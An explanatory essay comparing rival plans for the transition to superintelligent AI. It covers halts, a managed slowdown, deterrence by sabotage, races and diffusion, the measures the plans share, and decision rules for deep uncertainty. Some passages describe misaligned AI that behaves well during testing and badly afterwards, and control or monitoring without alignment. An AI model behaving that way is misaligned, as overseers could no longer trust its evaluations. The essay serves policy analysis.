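# Measures shared by rival plans for the transition to superintelligent AI

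## The rival plans and what each assumes

Superintelligent AI is hypothetical AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Several AI companies openly aim to build it. Since about 2023, researchers, entrepreneurs, nonprofits and governments have published transition plans, which are proposals for how the world should get through its arrival. The plans differ on most of the important questions, including whether superintelligence is a few years away or an incoherent idea, whether engineers can make it safe, and whether the United States and China could ever strike a deal over it. Yet many of them include the same practical steps, such as guarding AI models against theft, tracking AI chips and giving governments the staff to test AI systems.

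### Basic terms

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, until the model performs well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

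Training takes compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that the chips perform. The chips are expensive and only a few companies can make them, so a government can monitor compute far more easily than it can monitor ideas.

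Alignment means getting AI systems to act as their makers or users intend. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person intends harm. A misaligned system follows its design or instructions, but these failed to capture what people wanted. Developers can't write a better goal directly into the system's weights. They have to train and test the system, and a clever enough one might behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

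An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that would begin once AI systems did AI research, with each system helping to build a better one. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave his own estimate of a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such loop leads to superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, in the world where people must build and deploy it, and that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

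### Seven plans

The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long been among the most pessimistic about AI risk. Scher and colleagues, who work there, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and supervises those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Some models that were already public in 2025 were trained with slightly more compute than the ban would allow. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold every year, so a limit on training runs alone would become less effective over time.

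This halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues do not specify the conditions for ending it, but suggest that alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of solving the problems in their field. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and they call it an irresponsible gamble to hand the research to early AI systems that might themselves be misaligned. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping, so readers can accept the plan without sharing their pessimism. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, but Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger would be willing. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up.

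The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a managed slowdown called Plan A. It is a year-by-year story, which Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, retells in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human minds. Operators guard those systems closely and have them work on alignment. Around 2040, once people trust the results, governments give aligned AI the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. According to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

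The AI Futures Project does not recommend a halt lasting many decades, mainly because it expects any agreement to decay, as US–Russian nuclear arms control did. Chips that a government hid from the auditors, perhaps 1.5% of the world's stock, could also support a dangerous secret project after a decade or more. In the project's scenario, China signs partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow Plan A, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

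*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a deterrence plan that does not depend on trust. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first by cyberattack and then, if necessary, by striking data centres. Since each side knows this, each has reason to hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and some openness about what goes on inside them. Threats of sabotage do little against terrorists, so the second part of the strategy borrows from the control of nuclear and chemical weapons to keep chips and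 the most dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. The third part concerns national competitiveness.

The best-known race plan is an older one, *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027 and that an intelligence explosion would follow. He expected the US government to take charge through something like the Manhattan Project. He thought alignment was hard but solvable, provided the United States had enough of a lead over China to slow down at the critical moment and do the work. The essay matters here mostly as history, but the idea is still in circulation, and the halt and slowdown plans include extensive arguments against it.

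The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House released on 23 July, is a race plan of a different kind. Its opening, as quoted by Asia Times, describes a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, notes that the policy makes AI dominance a foundation of national security. The plan relies on private companies to win the race, while federal agencies remove regulations, support openly released models and speed up adoption. It has no timetable for superintelligence. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it directs agencies to fund research into making AI systems more understandable and controllable,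 on the ground that the military cannot rely on systems it cannot predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that depends on how fast people and institutions change. They compare it to electricity, whose productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Rapid progress in the laboratory does not refute this view, which concerns what happens after a model is released. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero and that research could settle the matter. They think people can keep control of AI without solving alignment first, through the testing, limited permissions, security and sector-by-sector regulation that already govern risky technology.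 Their diffusion plan calls for governments to spread the technology widely and build society's capacity to absorb shocks.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out defensive acceleration in an essay of November 2023 and a sequel in January 2025. He wants developers and their funders to speed up technologies that protect people, such as secure software, air filtration and early detection of epidemics, without concentrating power. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is only a few years away, so in the sequel he added an emergency measure, a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power. Scher and colleagues think building defences will fail against superintelligence. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence would eventually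 win, attackers may have the new tools before defenders have fixed their vulnerabilities.

| Plan | Goal | Who must act | Timing | Alignment | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement (halt) | Stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary | US and Chinese governments, then nearly all others | Possibly soon; nobody can predict it reliably | Not on track | Would join if its leaders understood the danger |
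| *AI 2040: Plan A* (managed slowdown) | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to about 2040 | US and Chinese leaders | Automated AI research likely before 2030 | Probably solvable, given years and help from human-level AI | Would sign a deal that both sides can check |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (deterrence) | Prevent any state's AI monopoly; keep dangerous AI from terrorists | National security agencies | Soon enough to plan for now | Unsolved, and dangerous to rush | A rival that the threat of sabotage restrains |
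| *Situational Awareness* (race, 2024) | Reach superintelligence first | A US government project | Human-level AI around 2027 | Hard but solvable with a lead | An adversary to outrun |
| US AI Action Plan (national dominance) | Build the largest AI ecosystem | US companies, with federal support | No date | A matter for research funding | The main competitor |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (diffusion) | Resilience and widely shared benefits | Regulators, firms and other institutions | Decades | Not a precondition for control | No strong reason for an arms race over safety |
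| Defensive acceleration | Keep defence ahead of attack | Developers and funders | Perhaps a few years | Uncertain | Needed only for the emergency brake |

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a midpoint between their account and the AI Futures Project's, because each rests on its own theory of how technology changes society. They add that if their account is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in turn rejects, among other things, the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

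Some policies that look prudent under one theory are harmful under the other. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of openly releasing powerful models. Open release spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could release an uncontrolled superintelligence if AI is not. Restricting who may build such models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market in a few firms if AI is a normal technology.

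Plan A has a similar weakness. While the two governments hold AI back, the world goes on building chips, and Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal then collapsed, a renewed race might run on ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is coming anyway, and is almost certain to be fatal, loses little if it comes faster. But if a shortage of compute would prevent any such explosion on the present path, and the risk of extinction is 10%, the stockpiled chips could cause the event the plan is meant to prevent. The AI Futures Project recognises the problem and proposes making the build-up reversible. For instance, US data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China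 to keep running. The plan relies heavily on these complex arrangements, which two governments that distrust each other would have to get right.

### Plans A to D

The name "Plan A" comes from a scheme that sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how many powerful people are willing to make sacrifices for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the amount of time each level would allow for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt also co-wrote the scenario *AI 2040*, which names six authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The scenario has its own labels, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

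| Plan | Who takes the risk seriously | Time for safety work (Greenblatt) | Label in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, enough for strong international cooperation | 10 years | Coordinated slowdown |
| B | The US government, without a deal | 1–3 years | Fight China |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Burn the lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none; the team works with limited compute | Race to superintelligence |

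To "burn the lead" is to use a lead over competitors to do safety work instead of going faster. The plan labels have changed in meaning over time. In 2025 Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow who worked with the AI Futures Project, used "burn the lead" for Plan B, where the US government first builds a lead of at least a year, sabotaging Chinese projects if necessary. *AI 2040* also includes a Plan S, for shutting everything down, which is close to what MIRI wants. Supporters of Plans A and S each see some merit in the other plan. In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce the evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down.

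The scheme is mainly useful for separating what people hope for from what they expect. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh judged Plan A much the safest of the four but also the least likely, and thought C or D probable. *AI 2040* later gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Aschenbrenner's plan depended on the US government using its lead for caution once it had one. Narayanan and Kapoor are a partial exception because they describe what they consider the median outcome, though they too call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. The US Action Plan is already official policy, so it does not depend on persuading anyone to adopt it.

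Most of these plans describe a future their writers want, but governments will use the measures in whatever conditions arise. Officials who began a register of AI chips to verify a treaty would still have the register if the treaty talks failed, and a later administration could use it to compete in an AI race. Greenblatt is fairly relaxed about this. Mowshowitz quotes him as calling Plan A "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and openness between rivals are useful even when the rest goes badly. Kokotajlo is more worried about one form of partial implementation. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he said that if governments bought time, opened up research and spread AI widely but never made the build-up of chips reversible, a breakdown would leave them in a faster race than the one they had escaped.

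A measure that is sound as part of a plan can do damage when it is adopted without the rest of that plan. This matters less for measures supported by people who expect quite different worlds, and several measures have such support. MIRI, the deterrence theorists and the AI Futures Project all want to know where the chips are. Narayanan and Kapoor want more technical expertise inside government, as does the White House. Such agreement might mean that these measures would be useful whoever turns out to be right. It might also mean that their supporters read the same papers, or want the same tool for incompatible purposes.

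## Where rivals have found agreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. The group included Sayash Kapoor, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project published that scenario in April 2025, and it ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

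Carlini then brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*, and drafted an essay from their conversations. The others rewrote it until they thought it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It includes some forecasts for the next few years and makes six points about policy.

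### The joint essay's policy points

Both camps agree that alignment is unsolved and want more research on it, including how models work internally and how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They therefore want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. They still disagree about whether such precautions can work without alignment. *AI 2027* says the precautions can help manage weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

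Second, the rivals agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. The *AI 2027* writers add in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe, as happens in Plan A.

Rivals also agree that the law should require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine models during and at the end of training. They support better protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. They also think governments should build enough technical expertise to follow the industry, and can help test models, especially where national security is at stake.

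The camps also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, though they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". Finally, they want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion happening in secret. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that one would lead to superintelligence, think rapid secret progress would be dangerous, because nobody outside the company could oversee it or coordinate a response.

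This agreement is stronger evidence than most claims of consensus because the two camps had spent months arguing in public. However, the essay doesn't cover the theft of model weights or the tracking of AI chips, and its only remark on emergencies is about governments reacting appropriately to new developments. Narayanan and Kapoor may not object to those measures, but the essay they signed mostly calls for research and disclosure, which require much less of governments than controlling hardware does.

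### Two lists from 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, responded in August with a report. Its analysts found some empirical support for the letter's claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing would help rested more on qualitative arguments, which the analysts could not rule out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

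Given that doubt, they looked for measures that a government could take without first settling the argument. Each measure had to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
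- It does not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification technology, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. One recommendation is a larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the US Department of Commerce. According to the Institute for Progress, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has also recommended giving CAISI $50–100 million a year. Others include a data centre that outsiders could fully verify and guidelines for protecting model weights.

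The list also includes tighter export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer US lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. It is less obvious that the controls would be a low-regret measure. The third criterion is whether a measure is worth having if automated research turns out to be harmless, but none of the five criteria covers how China would respond. Chinese leaders might be less willing to negotiate if they saw the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and that would undermine the diplomatic recommendations on the same list.

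Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, published in July 2026, used a looser test. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked for measures that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many perspectives. Todd then favoured those that are most neglected relative to the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. The result was 11 priorities:

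1. Speed up research on alignment and on controlling misaligned AI.
2. Establish what AI can already do, through independent testing and compute tracking.
3. Agree on red lines and plan emergency responses, including an off-switch.
4. Work out how an international slowdown would operate.
5. Keep any company or country from dominating, and work towards a treaty that shares AI's benefits.
6. Secure AI companies against theft.
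7. Defend against engineered pandemics.
8. Prepare for questions that would follow human-level AI, such as the treatment of digital minds.
9. Prepare to use AI itself on all these problems.
10. Inform the public and train more people.
11. Improve the list.

Todd found these priorities by looking for agreement "among the people I most respect in the space", so how broad the consensus is depends on whom Todd respects. The list suggests that most of those people expect rapid change. The White House would be unlikely to see preparing a slowdown as neutral, and the tenth priority is there partly because most people treat AI as a normal technology. Todd also warns that every intervention could easily make things worse.

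### Two earlier surveys

Researchers looked for common ground before most of the current plans existed. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, reports a survey on 50 practices for companies that aim to build human-level AI. Of the 92 experts they asked, 51 replied, about half of them from such companies. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98% for several, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by third parties. Only 4.5% of all ratings were disagreements.

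Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and they chose mainly people with a record in AI safety and governance. The survey recorded respondents' sector and gender but not what they expected from AI. It therefore shows broad agreement within one field in 2023, but not whether people with rival forecasts wanted the same things.

An older survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, came closer to that question. In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird contacted 229 people with knowledge of AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future, and 107 replied. The survey asked respondents for their overall plan for managing advanced AI and, separately, how they would feel about funding each of 53 more specific goals. Researchers could check from the answers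 whether people who favour different plans support the same goals. But Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request, so the survey adds nothing to the public evidence of a consensus.

### Comparing the plans

The table compares the plans more directly, by what they recommend. "Required" means a plan would not work without the measure, and "not mentioned" means the text makes no recommendation about it. The joint essay stands in for the diffusion plan because it records what Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to sign alongside their opponents.

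| Measure | MIRI halt | Plan A | Deterrence plan | US Action Plan | Joint essay | Institute for Progress | Todd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure model weights | Supported | Required | Required | Supported | Not mentioned | Supported | Supported |
| Track AI chips | Required | Required | Required | Supported | Not mentioned | Supported | Supported |
| Government capacity to monitor and test AI | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
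| Emergency preparation | Supported | Required | Required | Supported | Not mentioned | Supported | Supported |
| Alignment research | Required | Required | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Export controls on chips | Required | Enforce or repeal | Supported | Supported | Not mentioned | Supported | Not mentioned |
| A single national AI project | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposed |
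| Open release of the most capable models | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Supported | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposed |

Only government capacity and alignment research have support in every column. Chip tracking and model weight security have support in every column except the joint essay, so the evidence for them comes from people who either fear superintelligence or want to beat China.

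The row for emergency preparation shows almost as much support, but it combines quite different measures. Scher and colleagues want governments to practise responding to incidents. The Institute for Progress wants government and industry to plan for the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities. Plan A would give each superpower the means to disable data centres that its rival built after the deal. A government could easily adopt the first measure without considering the third.

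Export controls have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues want China inside the agreement and would use export controls mainly against countries that stay outside it, while the White House wants to use them against China. Kokotajlo's near-term suggestions for US policy, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, include "enforcing or repealing export controls" as a single item, presumably because badly enforced controls encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to trace. The same list also includes a more divisive rule requiring companies to use most of their compute, perhaps 80%, to serve customers rather than do research.

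Few of these planners still defend a national project. Aschenbrenner's plan relied on one, but the deterrence theorists would expect rivals to sabotage it, and Todd objects that a single leading project could gain undue power and would leave the world with no backup if it went wrong.

The plans are more evenly divided on open release than the table suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor favour it in their own work, as does the White House. Opponents also differ in how firmly they oppose it. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a defender of Plan A wrote that the plan would still work without its ban on open weights. Todd is more worried, arguing that releasing everything would eventually include the ability to make advanced biological weapons.

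### How wording creates agreement

Some of the agreement depends on leaving out the details. Schuett and colleagues scored responses to each practice from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Safety restrictions on the use of models averaged 1.8, but more specific practices, such as releasing models in stages or keeping unsafe ones closed, averaged about 1.3. Third-party audits also averaged 1.8, but notifying a government before releasing a powerful model averaged only 0.9 overall and 0.5 among company employees.

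The researchers suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. They also note that the survey did not specify when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have had the next year in mind and others a more distant future. They still consider the high agreement a useful foundation for more detailed standards. The scores are only weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the narrower statements often differ from the broader ones in substance as well as precision. A better test would randomly assign respondents to rate either a vague or a specific version of the same practice.

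The plans support transparency but disagree about what AI companies should disclose and to whom. The joint essay wants developers to tell the public about capabilities, safety methods and incidents, and *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for an AI transition, also recommends reporting requirements. The Institute for Progress would make companies disclose how they manage risks, but it opposes a legal duty to publish technical data on AI progress and the automation of research. Scher and colleagues want AI companies to share information privately with officials about their latest work.

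Plan A goes much further. Under the version the AI Futures Project prefers in its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, nearly all the algorithms, code and experiments of leading AI developers would become public at once. The project also considered two more secretive arrangements that would still allow research. In one, auditors would publish partly redacted reports, and in the other, researchers would live and work inside a sealed data centre. The project very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% with redacted reports and 14% with the sealed data centre.

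The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and it thinks outside experts would catch mistakes that a few officials and company employees would miss. MIRI, whose proposed halt would restrict research into better algorithms, would see the leaks as a serious danger. Officials from the governments each organisation prefers could sign a statement in favour of transparency and then disagree about whether to publish a single training method.

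Rival plans conflict less over security, but their aims for it also differ. *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls for protecting model weights even from hostile states while publishing most of the research behind them. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep both the weights and the research secret. Todd doubts that companies can yet keep out a determined state, and recommends better security mainly to reduce the number of attackers who could steal a model and to make theft take longer.

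## What would make a shared measure robust

Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the futures that the rival plans describe. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a report for the US research organisation RAND, calls this kind of situation deep uncertainty. It arises when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how to value them. The report is about long-term policy in general, but the description fits AI well. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, which can give different answers from the same numbers, so it matters which rule people have in mind when they call a measure robust.

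### Four decision rules

Suppose a government must choose among four AI policies without knowing which of three worlds it is in. In one world, AI spreads gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. AI soon automates AI research in the other two, which differ only in whether engineers can solve alignment in time. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| Policy | Gradual change | Fast, alignment solvable | Fast, alignment out of reach |
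|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Require reports but hire nobody to read them | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Build capacity to test AI | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| License developers strictly now | 4 | 7 | 8 |

One policy strictly dominates another if it does better in every world. Building capacity dominates requiring reports that nobody reads, so the government can reject the reporting requirement without estimating any probabilities. Dominance is the least controversial of the rules, but it rarely settles a choice. Here, each of the three remaining policies is best in some world, so none dominates the others.

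Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, goes further. The regret of a policy in a given world is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available there:

Regret(policy, world) = best payoff in that world − payoff of the policy in that world

Building capacity has regrets of 1, 0 and 5. The largest regret is 5 for building capacity, 6 for licensing and 8 for waiting. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so the government builds capacity.

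The usual objection to minimax regret is that it gives the worst case great weight however unlikely it is. If building capacity were worth 1 rather than 3 in the last column, its largest regret would rise to 7 and the rule would require the government to choose licensing. This would be true even if the world in that column had a 1% chance and gradual change had the other 99%, although licensing would then have an average payoff of about 4 and building capacity about 9. Lempert and colleagues note that Savage himself described this problem. A defender can reply that someone who knows the odds should use them. But people facing deep uncertainty often have some idea of the odds, and minimax regret gives them no way to use it.

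The choice of worlds matters just as much. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, argue that planners who use such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. A group whose members all expect superintelligence soon might well leave out the gradual-change column, and licensing would then win easily, with a largest regret of 1.

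Anderson and Zachary also warn that people can game a regret rule by adding options. Suppose someone adds a complete halt, worth 0, 3 and 12 in the three worlds. The halt has a largest regret of 10, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best payoff in the last world from 8 to 12, which raises the largest regret of building capacity from 5 to 9. Licensing's largest regret stays at 6, so the rule now favors licensing, although the payoffs of licensing and building capacity haven't changed.

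A third approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. Lempert and colleagues build on it in a method called robust decision making. They look for strategies that perform reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the values of everyone involved in the decision. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a candidate strategy fails. The analysts then revise the strategy and search again. The result is often a description of the conditions that favour each strategy, rather than a single best strategy. An early study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two in 1,611 simulated futures. It favoured the mixture if serious climate damage and certain market failures were both at least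 moderately likely.

In the table, building capacity and licensing both pass in every world if the threshold is 3, but only licensing does if it is 4. Somebody has to set the threshold, and Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, found no guidance in the robust decision making literature on what counts as a small regret. They prefer a fixed threshold to one based on regret, partly because adding an option cannot change whether another option passes a fixed threshold. They also think regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, no policy would have any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. The same would be true if AI caused human extinction and nobody could have prevented it.

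Mogensen and Thorstad also object that preferring the policy that passes in the most worlds treats the worlds as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. Splitting gradual change into three columns, for slow, moderate and uneven adoption, would improve the score of every policy that does well under gradual change. The problem is less serious for a policy that passes in every world.

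The table leaves out option value because it treats every choice as final. A government with good testers could learn which world it is in and change course. Suppose that in the last world it could still switch to licensing in time to get 7 rather than 3. If that world has a one-in-four chance, the ability to switch adds 1 to the expected value.

But officials can also switch by mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that change is gradual, in which case licensing would reduce the payoff from 9 to 4. If officials respond to 80% of real dangers but also license needlessly in 40% of gradual cases, the expected gain is 0.8 and the expected loss is 1.0, so the government would be better off without the ability to switch.

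So the value of an option depends on who will hold it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues, in discussing extinction risk, that leaving a decision to later generations does not help if the people or other agents who then make it are indifferent or malicious.

### What an endorsement shows

These rules compare policies across worlds, but the effect of a shared measure also depends on what governments do next. Let *V(m; w, p)* be the difference that measure *m* makes in world *w* when governments carry out plan *p*, with positive values meaning that the measure improves the outcome.

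Planners usually recommend a measure with one world and one plan in mind. If they expect world *w*<sub>1</sub> and propose plan *p*<sub>1</sub>, their endorsement is evidence that *V(m; w*<sub>1</sub>*, p*<sub>1</sub>*)* is positive, but not evidence about what the measure does if they are wrong about the world or if governments adopt the measure and ignore the rest of the plan.

One example is a law that lets officials decide what the largest data centres may run. Supporters of a halt want it to enforce a ban, supporters of a race want it so that the government can pool computing power in one national project, and supporters of diffusion want it for responding to ordinary accidents, such as by shutting down a malfunctioning system. The values below are again invented, and each compares a plan's outcome with the law to its outcome without it.

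| Plan governments follow | World: alignment out of reach | World: alignment solvable with a lead | World: gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | +5 | −3 | −2 |
| Race | −5 | +4 | −2 |
| Diffusion | +1 | −1 | +1 |

All three groups endorse the law because each scores it as positive when its own plan is followed in the kind of world it expects. Of the six cases that pair one group's plan with another group's world, five are negative. If governments race when alignment is out of reach, the law helps them build an uncontrollable system sooner. If they halt when a lead would have allowed them to solve alignment, the law makes the halt stricter and helps a less careful rival catch up. In a world of gradual change, using the law to race or to halt deprives people of useful services.

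The law has an average value of about 3.3 in the matched cases and −2 in the mixed ones. If the cases within each group are equally likely, the law does more good than harm only when governments follow the right plan more than 37.5% of the time. Governments choosing at random would follow the right plan 33% of the time. They might do somewhat better than that, since visible danger would push them towards caution, but unanimous support for the law is not in itself a reason to think they would.

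Several of the planners doubt that governments will carry out their plans, so by their own account the matched cases are unlikely. Some consider what happens if governments carry out only part of a plan. Kokotajlo, for example, worries that a failed deal could leave rivals racing with far more chips. This is a claim about a mixed case, and it is more useful for judging robustness than another endorsement would be.

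A complete test would also need a row for governments that follow no plan. A measure passes if its value is acceptable in every case that people take seriously, though the value need not be positive in all of them. The best candidates are measures whose effects depend little on what governments do next. Even guarding model weights against theft may only prolong one developer's lead if nobody uses the extra time. The "no-regrets" label from climate policy covers only part of this test, because it is about whether a measure is worthwhile if the danger never comes.

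Outsiders seldom know what companies and agencies would do in an emergency, which is one obstacle to robustness. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) defines robustness partly as whether policies and institutions still function when their assumptions fail. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their intended responses to a common set of scenarios. Analysts could use the filings to estimate some of the mixed cases. Organisations might not do what they filed in a real crisis, though, and Mengesha suggests bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act.

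### Which strategies governments can leave

The best overall strategy depends heavily on how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to replace people in any job they can do remotely. If AI won't reach that point for more than 20 years, governments can probably rely on cooperation, ordinary regulation and defensive technology. Researchers would then have time to try fundamentally different approaches, even if alignment is very hard.

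If superintelligent AI is less than five years away and alignment is fairly easy, a race becomes more attractive, because international agreements are slow and criminals could obtain dangerous systems before defences are ready. If time is short and alignment is nearly impossible, who wins a race doesn't matter, and only a halt helps. A halt may also make sense when alignment is easy, if AI arrives too quickly for society to prepare for its misuse.

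Some strategies are much easier to leave than others. Governments that begin by cooperating can gradually tighten their limits until development halts, or start racing if talks collapse. Leaving a race is harder, because rivals will have started crash programmes and will have little reason to trust an offer to stop. Governments could move from a halt to cautious cooperative development, but if chips had kept improving, they would face the same danger of a sudden surge as in Plan A. A failed halt can be worse than none if it mainly slows the most careful developers.

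This gives governments a reason to start with cooperation when they are unsure, and to be wary of measures that commit them to a race. The reason is weaker if time is very short. A government that expects to switch strategy in five years gains nothing from being able to switch if the decisive events happen in two.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026 by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, bases a strategy on option value. It argues from four premises that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well later.

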